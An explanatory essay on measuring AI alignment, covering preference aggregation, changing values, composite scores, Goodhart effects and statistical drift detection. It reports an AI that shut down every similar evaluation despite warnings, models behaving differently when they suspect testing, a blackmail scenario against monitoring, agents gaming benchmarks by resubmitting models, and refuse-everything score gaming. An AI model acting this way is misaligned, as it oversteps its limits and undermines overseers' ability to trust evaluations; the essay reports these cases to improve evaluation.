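When a landlord uses an AI assistant to write to a tenant, his own values have a strong claim to be the standard on matters that are mostly his business. He knows the tenant and how much rent he can afford to lose, and an assistant that overruled him on the letter's tone would be patronizing. But if the letter misstates the tenant's rights, the tenant suffers the harm.

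A representative sample of the public suits choices that one company makes for everybody, such as how a chatbot answers political questions by default, because otherwise the company's staff would make those choices alone. But most people in the sample may know or care little about a particular issue. The people affected by it often know things that others don't, such as how it feels to receive an eviction letter, and they have a reason to care. Their judgement is probably the best evidence of harm. However, someone has to decide who counts as affected, and tenants may object even to a fair demand for rent.

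Anyone can read a written standard and argue with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes this case for the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A written standard can also protect a minority from something that most people would accept. It stays the same until someone revises it, so estimates from different dates are easier to compare. But readers interpret it differently, and people who had no part in writing it may not accept its authority.

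An evaluator can use more than one of these. The landlord can judge the letter's tone, the written rules can settle what it may say about the law, and tenants can say whether it is threatening. Reporting the three results separately would be more useful to the developer than averaging them.

### What one preference score leaves out

People disagree even within one group. Evaluators often ignore this and fit everyone's choices with a single Bradley-Terry score for each option. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what such a score represents.

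Suppose people compare three replies to a user who asks whether assisted dying is ever right. One gives an opinion, one sets out the arguments on each side, and one is a refusal to discuss the question.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Opinion | Arguments | Refusal |
| 40% | Arguments | Refusal | Opinion |

The opinion is the majority's first choice, and it beats each of the other replies by 60% to 40%. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives a different winner. It scores each reply by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others:

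opinion: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60

arguments: (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70

refusal: (0.40 + 0) / 2 = 0.20

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count when data are unlimited and every pair is equally common. In this example, the arguments would score about 0.31 higher than the opinion. The model would therefore predict that 58% of people prefer the arguments to the opinion, although 60% prefer the opinion.

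The arguments may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks them last. But if the evaluator removed the refusal, which nobody ranks first, the opinion would win. People can also exploit the rule. If just over a third of those who favour the opinion pretended to prefer the refusal to the arguments, the opinion would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

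A single score also loses how much people care. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most of them come from well-off families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so a model trained on everyone's choices learns to mention it less. Say the information costs 80% of students 1 unit of satisfaction each and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 units. The average effect is

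0.20 × 20 − 0.80 × 1 = +3.2

yet the information loses 80% of its comparisons. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case. However, giving strong preferences full weight has its own danger, because a few people with extreme views could then outweigh everyone else.

The paper's remedy is to fit each option with a spread of possible scores. In one test, half of the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the method received no labels showing which was which. The replies explained 89% of the variation in fitted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. An unexpectedly low figure can alert an evaluator to a hidden disagreement.

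The researchers also tried judging each reply by the low end of its spread. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply, one version of this method ranked the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a single score. That version was only slightly worse than the single score at recognising helpful replies. But the spread doesn't show who disagrees, so an evaluator who knows which raters are tenants would do better to give tenants a separate score.

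### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared a written standard, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

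The 80% measures how well two standards agree, not how any model behaves. It would be easier to interpret if we knew how often participants agreed with each other. It may also overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, so the ranker could have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like. OpenAI could check this by running the ranker without the Spec and seeing how far agreement falls.

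OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, adopting some and rejecting others. It acknowledged that participants had judged individual replies without weighing wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically, but it means the company still decided which public views would count.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to find out why people preferred some replies. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and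 colleagues say this version often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives.

They then scored new replies by these criteria and asked 982 people to rank the replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, but it placed higher in the group's combined ranking in about 75% of pairs. The scores evidently reflect the group's preferences better than those of individual members, so an assistant that scored well could still disappoint many users.

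### Separating ends from means

People's choices between AI replies depend on both what they want and what they expect each reply to do. Someone who wants a suicidal user to live may still choose the wrong reply because she misjudges which one would help. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the public about objectives and left experts to decide how to achieve them.

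The researchers tried this on three kinds of mental health question. About 300 Americans discussed what good and bad outcomes would look like, and GPT-4 turned widely shared statements into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts refined the drafts, and another group of about 300 people voted on them. Overall support for the final sets of objectives was 96% to 98%, and it was at least 92% in every segment of the population by age, religion, party and so on.

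Experts then wrote rules for the model's behaviour and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model grades how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the score is the weighted average of the grades. If a reply follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2,

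score = (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5

On 65 replies, these scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' judgements of how well the replies served the objectives. That is a good result for a measure that needs so few resources, although the sample is small.

Support is near-unanimous partly because the researchers removed the most disputed objectives, keeping only those that more than 75% of people supported overall and more than 66% supported in every segment. The public never judged the rules or the final replies. The weights averaged only 0.35, so many experts expected a typical rule to make no difference to a given objective, or even to hurt it. The score is therefore best read as experts' judgement of how well a reply serves aims that nearly everyone shares. That may be enough for a reply to a suicidal user, since few people dispute the aim, but it would be of little use for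 a question about abortion law.

### Measuring conflict within a group

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure the disagreement itself. Their score for a group of people and AI agents is roughly the probability that two members picked at random have conflicting goals, reduced when they don't care much about the matter:

misalignment = average over all pairs of [ c × √(w₁ × w₂) ]

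Here c is the conflict between two members' goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the importance each member gives to the matter.

The paper's example is a shop with a customer, a retailer and an AI that recommends products. For groceries, all three have similar goals, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer's goal is to avoid impulse purchases while the AI's is to maximise the bill, and the score is 0.42. Averaging the two gives 0.26, which hides the conflict over household goods. For those goods, the paper's inputs also imply a score of 0.70 for the customer and the AI alone, the pair that matters most to anyone asking whether the AI serves the customer.

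Adding more customers makes the score misleading. If a single AI completely opposed a goal shared by 99 customers, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs would be in conflict, so the score would be just 0.02. The measure is useful for showing how divided a group is before someone averages its preferences, but it shouldn't replace an estimate of how well the AI fits each group. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflicts and weights in the shopping example themselves, so anyone applying the score to a real case would first have to measure them. The score describes a single moment, but researchers could recalculate it to see how divisions change.

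### Changed values and unstable answers

A person's values can change too. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that people often answer the same question differently within days, and they tried to separate this inconsistency from a change in how people decide. For each person, they fitted a rule to each session's choices that predicted those choices from the patients' features. They then checked how often the rules from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce.

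| | Similar rules across sessions | Shifting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated cases | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but similar rules were probably applying the same priorities inconsistently. The 49 with steady answers but shifting rules look more like people whose priorities were changing, even though their answers to the six repeated cases didn't show it. We can't estimate how common such change is from the table, because the researchers divided people at the median on both measures.

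The separation is also imperfect, because a rule fitted to 60 inconsistent choices will vary from session to session even if the person's values stay the same. This may partly explain why the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65).

Comparing shorter and longer gaps between sessions provides better evidence. Random inconsistency should be about as large over one day as over ten, while a lasting change should leave later answers further from the first ones. The rules agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people who were unstable in both ways, predictions from one session's choices became significantly less accurate over time in three of four tests. This suggests that the instability was not only noise, though growing fatigue could produce the same pattern.

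The researchers argue that alignment should follow legitimate changes in people's values and ignore arbitrary ones. An evaluator can't distinguish the two by looking only at people's choices, so they would also have to ask for people's reasons.

### When the AI changes the values

An AI may also influence the values that people use to judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant learned to soothe her worries about her health, she might end up eating badly and feeling fully satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

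Another of their examples shows how much the choice of standard can matter. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. By his original values, each exposure is worth −100, but once he believes, each is worth 100. Suppose it does this ten times:

| Values used as the standard | Score |
|---|---|
| Bob's original values | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 |
| His values at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
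| His final values | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A company would get the second result if it measured Bob's satisfaction as he went along, and the third if it asked him at the end. Either result would make the AI look well aligned.

Using his original values avoids this, but prevents people from learning. A therapy chatbot that judged its success by a patient's original values would reinforce the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Original values can also favour influencing the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his original values, the assistant should push him into it and keep him there.

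Judging by present values respects the person who has to live with the result, but as Bob's case shows, it can reward an AI for changing that person. A third option is to use the values someone would endorse on reflection, with better information and fewer biases. This allows for growth without approving every change, but someone has to decide what counts as good reflection, and an AI that helped Bob reflect could influence the outcome.

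Some other proposals judge the AI by the values people would have had without it. Others approve its conduct only if that conduct is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values people could come to hold. The second rule protects Bob, but it often permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

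This is a serious problem for training, where a developer has to choose which values the AI will pursue, but less so for measurement, where an evaluator can report a score for each set of values. If an assistant scores well on its users' original, present and reflective values, the choice among them hardly matters. If the scores differ as much as Bob's do, the evaluator should investigate how the users' values changed before calling the assistant aligned.

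### Separating changes in the model from changes in people

When both the model and people's values have changed, comparing two overall scores can mislead. Suppose the old model scored 0.80 against the old values, and the new model scores 0.78 against the new ones. It may look as if the model got worse. But if the new model scores 0.83 against the old values, we can split the change:

model: 0.83 − 0.80 = +0.03

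people: 0.78 − 0.83 = −0.05

total: +0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02

By the standard its developers were originally aiming for, the model improved, but people's values moved away from it by more.

This calculation changes the model first and the values second. Reversing the order requires a fourth score, for the old model against the new values. If that score is 0.75, both orders give the same result. If it is 0.79, they don't:

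| Order | Model's contribution | People's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Values first | 0.78 − 0.79 = −0.01 | 0.79 − 0.80 = −0.01 |

This could happen if the new model gives more warnings, which people used to welcome but now find patronising. The new model is then better than the old one by people's old values, but slightly worse by their new ones. Averaging the two orders attributes +0.01 to the change in the model and −0.03 to the change in people, but this split is only a convention, because the effect depends on both changes.

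The right figure to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding which model to offer today should compare them by today's values, on which the old model scores slightly higher (0.79 against 0.78). Someone judging whether the developers achieved what they set out to do should use the old values, on which the new model scores 0.03 higher. An evaluator who has kept the old model's replies to the same prompts can get the fourth score by having people judge those replies again.

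Written standards change too. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that the company's models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but the Spec had also changed since then. OpenAI believed that most of the gain came from better alignment, though some might have come from the policy updates. Scoring both systems against both versions of the Spec would show whether OpenAI was right.

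The split also doesn't show why people's values changed. If users gradually adopt the opinions of an assistant they talk to every day, the alignment estimate will rise, and the calculation will attribute the rise to the change in people's values even though the assistant caused that change. To test for this, a company could delay access for a random group of willing users and survey them and the users with access at the start and end of the delay. If the values of those with access moved towards the assistant's and the others' did not, the assistant probably caused the shift.

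## How can many measurements become one quantity?

An evaluator who has used several of these methods may have user ratings, an audit score for each kind of misbehaviour and a rate of incidents in real use. The manager deciding whether to release the model would like one figure. A composite score combines several measurements into one using a stated rule.

### Building a composite score

The evaluator first chooses the dimensions. If nobody measures flattery, a model can become more flattering without any effect on the score.

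The measurements then need a common scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small models. They scored each benchmark by

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap, and so does a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same footing, but it magnifies small changes near the top, where a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 counts as −1. It also measures improvement rather than level. A model that climbs from 0.20 to 0.60 gets 0.5, while one that stays at 0.90 gets 0.

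Next come the weights. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of a training method meant to prevent misalignment, averages ten numbers equally. Eight are dimensions from Petri audits, and the other two come from separate scenarios. In one of these, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a new monitoring system. The stated reason for counting each Petri dimension separately is that they track quite different forms of misalignment. That is sensible, but it gives Petri 80% of the total. Suppose a model scores 10% for misalignment on every Petri dimension, 60% in the blackmail scenario and 40% in the other:

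ten equal parts: (8 × 10 + 60 + 40) / 10 = 18%

three equal evaluations: (10 + 60 + 40) / 3 ≈ 37%

Equal weighting can therefore mean very different things. Ideally the weights would reflect how often each failure occurs and how much harm it does. If the dimensions are different groups' standards, the weights also determine whose values count, as with the landlord and the tenant.

Finally, the composite score needs an uncertainty estimate. If the dimensions' errors are independent, its standard error is √(Σ w² × se²), where w is each dimension's weight and se its standard error. For three equally weighted dimensions with standard errors of 0.02, this gives 0.012. If their errors always moved together, the result would be 0.02. Neither figure includes doubt about the weights, so the evaluator should recompute the score with other reasonable weights.

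### Means, minimums and thresholds

Consider two models:

| | Honesty | Fairness | Care with users' files | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A and B have the same mean because A's higher scores for honesty and fairness offset its lower score for care with files, but those strengths are unlikely to make up for the loss to someone whose files A has deleted. The tie also depends on equal weights, since B would have the higher mean if care with files counted for more.

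Chen and colleagues combined their closed fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32, and a model that scores at or below the baseline on any benchmark gets 0 overall. The method is this severe because they set zero at each benchmark's baseline. The geometric mean of model A's original scores is 0.916, hardly different from 0.92.

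If the minimum is used, high scores on some dimensions can't offset a low score on another, but the result is sensitive to noise. If a model's true score were 0.92 on each of 36 dimensions, with independent standard errors of 0.02, the lowest measured score would typically be about 0.88. Adding dimensions would lower it further even though the model hadn't changed.

Thresholds let the evaluator demand more where failure is worse. If every score has to reach 0.90, B passes and A fails. If honesty and fairness have to reach 0.95 but care with files only 0.75, A passes and B fails. Noise affects thresholds too. With standard errors of 0.02, a model whose true scores were all 0.92 would miss at least one of three 0.90 thresholds in about 40% of repeated tests. Chen and colleagues allowed for noise when they checked whether safety training had damaged a model's general abilities. They rejected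 a method only if the trained model's whole 95% interval on some ability test lay below the original model's. This rule is lenient when the test is small, because the trained model's interval is then wide and less likely to lie entirely below the original's.

### Pooling readings of the same thing

A composite combines different qualities. Sometimes an evaluator has two readings of the same quality and wants the best single estimate. The usual method weights each reading by its precision, which is 1/se². For readings of 0.90 (standard error 0.03) and 0.80 (standard error 0.02),

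pooled = (0.90 / 0.03² + 0.80 / 0.02²) / (1 / 0.03² + 1 / 0.02²) ≈ 0.83

with a standard error of about 0.017. This looks like an improvement on either reading, but the readings are 0.10 apart, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.03² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.036. They differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 180 such pairs.

More likely, the two readings measure different things, or one of them is biased. The 0.90 might come from ordinary conversations and the 0.80 from scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In that case 0.83 describes neither, and the evaluator should report both readings and find out why they differ. A random-effects model, common in medical research, treats the disagreement as a further source of uncertainty. A standard version gives 0.85 with a standard error of 0.05, which reflects the uncertainty better, although two readings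 provide very little evidence about how much methods vary in general.

Precision is a poor guide to the weights in a composite. Evaluators usually have the least data on rare, serious failures, so weighting measurements by precision would leave those failures with almost no effect on the composite.

### Errors that methods share

Pooling by precision assumes that the methods' errors are independent. If the methods share an error, adding more of them helps little, just as it helps little to consult more experts who have all read the same papers. Suppose each method has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and all of them also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The pooled estimate then has a standard error of 0.033 with two methods and 0.031 with ten.

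Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on audits, monitoring of training, internal use, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities, and describes such sources as often independent. They were independent in one important respect, since internal use revealed a problem whose severity had not been clear from the audits or the monitoring of training. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Long sessions on networked computers had been hard to imitate in the audits, and monitoring of training had found only loosely similar behaviour.

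The sources may fail together in other respects. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested. If this makes the model behave better, the tests overstate how well it behaves, and a second set of artificial scenarios would probably do the same. A technical fault also let the programs that calculate rewards see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model. If it taught the model to write reasoning that looks good, every method that relies on reading the reasoning would give misleading results.

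### Rate and risk

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 actions and takes 1 million actions a day. Its successor misbehaves half as often but is so useful that people have it take 10 million:

old model: 1,000,000 × 2 / 100,000 = 20 incidents a day

new model: 10,000,000 × 1 / 100,000 = 100 incidents a day

The new model is better aligned by the usual measure, but there are five times as many incidents. If each incident does more damage because people trust the new model with more important work, expected harm rises more than fivefold.

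In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but said the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. Anthropic gave three reasons for the greater risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Its methods are often less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it usually works well on its own, users are tempted to watch it less.

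The statement is a coherent judgement without a number, but an evaluator could make the calculation explicit. Anthropic's risk assessment separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that it succeeds. If a new model makes 1 attempt per million actions instead of 2, but 30% of attempts succeed instead of 10%, successful attempts rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per million actions. An alignment estimate covers only the attempts. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.

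Risk can also fall without any improvement in alignment, as it did when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Mythos 5 later scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests. Working out which model was riskier would require knowing who used each one, for what, and under how much supervision.

### Training towards the score

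Developers who have a score naturally try to raise it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the problem with this to Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form, that people spoil a measure by making it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that during training the score usually keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then declines.

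Chen and colleagues measured the effect directly. One team of AI agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes, and saw the model's score on only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

They then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Three teams each worked towards a different benchmark, and each made progress on its own benchmark. On three refusal benchmarks that a team hadn't seen, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03. The measure was also easy to cheat, since a model that refuses everything never assists with anything harmful. On one benchmark, methods that a separate check had rejected for refusing too many harmless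 requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the rest closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Targeting several benchmarks worked much better. When the agents had to improve three to five at once, the top method for each of the ten failures also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may have brought little benefit. In Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are better, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods for each of two failures, and that the small models may have reached the limit of how safe they could become.

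Choosing the method with the highest score also inflates that score. If about 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the method's true value, which is 0.08 when the standard error is 0.03. Some of the agents evidently noticed this, because the most common form of cheating was to resubmit an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

A developer that keeps training until its model passes has the same problem. *nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that this guarantees a model that passes the tests, so a pass is no longer clear evidence of alignment. Suppose a test catches 90% of badly aligned models. If a developer tries ten bad versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

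The main defence is to hold some measures back. Chen and colleagues used one set of benchmarks for training, a hidden set to choose among the leading methods, and Petri as a final test that played no part in the choice. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, with its audits and monitors as the final test. When these reveal a problem, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it, use that test to develop a remedy, and train on data that differs from both. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated adjustment against an evaluation can make it unreliable even if the model never trains on it.

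Held-out measures become less independent with use, because every decision based on them gives the developer a little information. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, an AI agent tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using the model's Petri scores as a guide. The model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but because Petri had guided the training, it was no longer the independent check it had been in the main study. A new test would be needed to determine how much of the gain was real.

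### The Goal Drift Index

Two recent proposals offer a ready-made index. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a small open model revise its answers to coding, mathematical and factual questions up to 20 times. Their Goal Drift Index measures how far the latest answers have moved from the original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

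The meaning component measures the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution component measures how much the overall spread of recent answers has shifted. Structure covers features such as length and lists, and vocabulary compares word frequencies. The process stops if the index passes a threshold, set at 0.44.

The weights have some justification because the researchers fitted them to human judgements of whether an answer had drifted. But the researchers had only 54 observations from 18 tasks, and they don't report how well the index detects drift in other tasks. The components also aren't held to the same scale, since meaning and structure run from 0 to 1 but the formula for distribution doesn't limit it to that range.

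The larger problem is that the index doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. Correcting a dangerous answer counts as just as large a change as doing the reverse. If every structural feature at least doubled, that alone would add 0.21 to the index, nearly half the threshold, even if the advice stayed the same. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index may not reveal it.

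The paper's results don't settle whether the index works. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, well under the threshold, but a rule that stops the process at 0.44 helps keep it there. On the factual questions, separate checks recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, while the index averaged only 0.354. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled down, 173 of 189, as 27.5% in one place and 91.5%, the correct figure, in another. The index could be useful as a sign that something has changed and a person should look, but it isn't an estimate of alignment.

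### Ethical entropy

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, sorts replies into five classes: aligned help, misaligned help, justified refusal, unjustified refusal and irrelevance. "Ethical entropy" measures how widely a model's replies to a prompt spread over these classes:

S = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of replies in each class. The unit is the nat, which is simply the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. Spread is a strange thing to want less of, as some examples show:

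| Replies to one prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All misaligned help | 0 |
| 97% aligned help, 3% misaligned help | 0.13 |
| 97% misaligned help, 3% aligned help | 0.13 |
| Half aligned help, half justified refusal | 0.69 |

Fadli reports an average score of 0.12 for models with extensive alignment training and 0.70 for less aligned ones, and suggests that regulators could set a maximum of 0.2. A model that always gave harmful help would meet that limit, because it would get a perfect score.

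In the validation, the automatic classifier was right 94.2% of the time, and entropy calculated from its labels correlated at 0.91 with entropy calculated from people's labels. This is good evidence that software can calculate entropy reliably, but not that entropy tracks alignment.

The figures for drift don't fit together either. Fadli gives a rate of about 0.013 nats per step for less aligned models, over 1,000 simulated steps. At a constant rate, entropy would rise by 13 nats, but with five classes it can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61. In a chatbot example, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions. That is about 0.0007 per interaction, below the proposed alert level of 0.001, so the paper's example of drift would count as stable. Yet the alert program, which samples 50 replies at a time, would go off constantly, because entropy would jump by 0.098 if just one of 50 identical replies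 changed class.

An evaluator could use the same classifier to report the share of replies that are misaligned help or unjustified refusals, with a standard error. This would be much more useful than reporting the entropy.

### One number or a profile

There is a decent case for a single number. A release decision is yes or no, so somebody will combine the evidence anyway, perhaps by instinct and in a hurry. A rule written down beforehand makes it harder for a company to emphasise whichever dimension improved. One number is also easier to follow over time, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, a broad composite was harder to game than a single benchmark.

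But people who rely on a model need different things from it. A firm that lets a model reorganise its archive cares a great deal about model A's 0.80, while a novelist who uses it to discuss plots may not care at all. Publishing a profile with each dimension's score and uncertainty lets both apply their own weights and see a difference like the one between 0.90 and 0.80, which pooling would hide.

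Anyone can still add a summary to a published profile. Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview ends in a verdict of a few words, but it also discusses six ways the model could cause serious harm, so a reader who doubts the verdict can look for the step that went wrong. For a release decision, the evaluator could set a threshold for each grave failure, then compare only the models that pass, using a composite and an estimate of how many actions each model will take. A threshold of 0.90 for care with files would rule out model A before anyone compared the means.

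## How can real change be told from noise?

Suppose a model handles users' files safely in 92% of 500 test cases in March and in 90% of another 500 in June. The model may have become more careless, but an unchanged model would show a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, because its answers vary from run to run and one set of cases may happen to be harder.

Drift is a change in a system's behavioural tendencies between two dates or versions. Before reporting drift, an evaluator needs to know how much the readings vary when nothing has changed, and how small a change the test could detect.

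### Checking the test itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a behavioural test by running it twice on the same model to see whether the readings agree. He then runs it on models that he has deliberately changed by known amounts.

The test has three parts. The first has 30 questions about whether a model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. The second has 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The third part is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labels each reply as aligned or not, counting hedged replies as not aligned. The reading is the percentage of replies labelled aligned.

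Kaplan applied the test to two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B cannot.

To measure the noise, he had every version of both models answer every question twice. On self-interest, each version's two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as expected from chance alone. A 3-point gap between single runs of two different models would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

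This repeat test doesn't capture all the noise. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, the readings differed by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who plans monthly tests should therefore repeat the test on different days and machines.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on sets of 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers in each set ranged from none to all. He compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Even correct medical advice seemed to lower the models' refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so using the original models for comparison would have meant wrongly attributing some of that drop to the harmful answers.

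### Minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest real change that a test would find with a stated probability. Kaplan uses 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A real change of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance to 80%, so the minimum detectable change at that level is 2.8 standard errors. For a 90% chance, it is 16% larger.

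Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the standard error considerably. Suppose an old model passes 360 of 400 questions and a new one passes 348, a fall of 3 points. If each had faced its own 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, and the fall could easily be chance. Now suppose they faced the same 400. The new model failed 16 questions that the old one passed, passed 4 that the old one failed, and got the same result on the other 380. The standard error is then

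√(16 + 4 − (16 − 4)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 points, so the fall is about 2.7 standard errors. A question that both models find hard lowers both scores and no longer adds noise to the difference.

Kaplan pairs answers in this way, but he treats each question, rather than each wording, as the unit of evidence. Replies to six wordings of one question tend to agree, which made the variance of some comparisons up to three times what it would be if the replies were independent. At worst, 360 replies to the self-interest questions carried only as much information as 120 independent ones.

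The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable change requires four times as many questions. If a test with 30 questions can detect a 6-point change, it would need 120 to detect a 3-point change. A more consistent classifier would have helped much less in the comparisons Kaplan analysed, because the classifier's inconsistency caused only 2–16% of the variability.

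The smallest change the self-interest questions could detect was about 3 points in Qwen with its reasoning on. It was about 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with its reasoning off, because those models' answers varied more. For the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the test would usually miss a model that had started to comply with one more request in every ten.

Differences between low failure rates are even harder to tell from noise. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

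### A change that reasoning hid

The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved, in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
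| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

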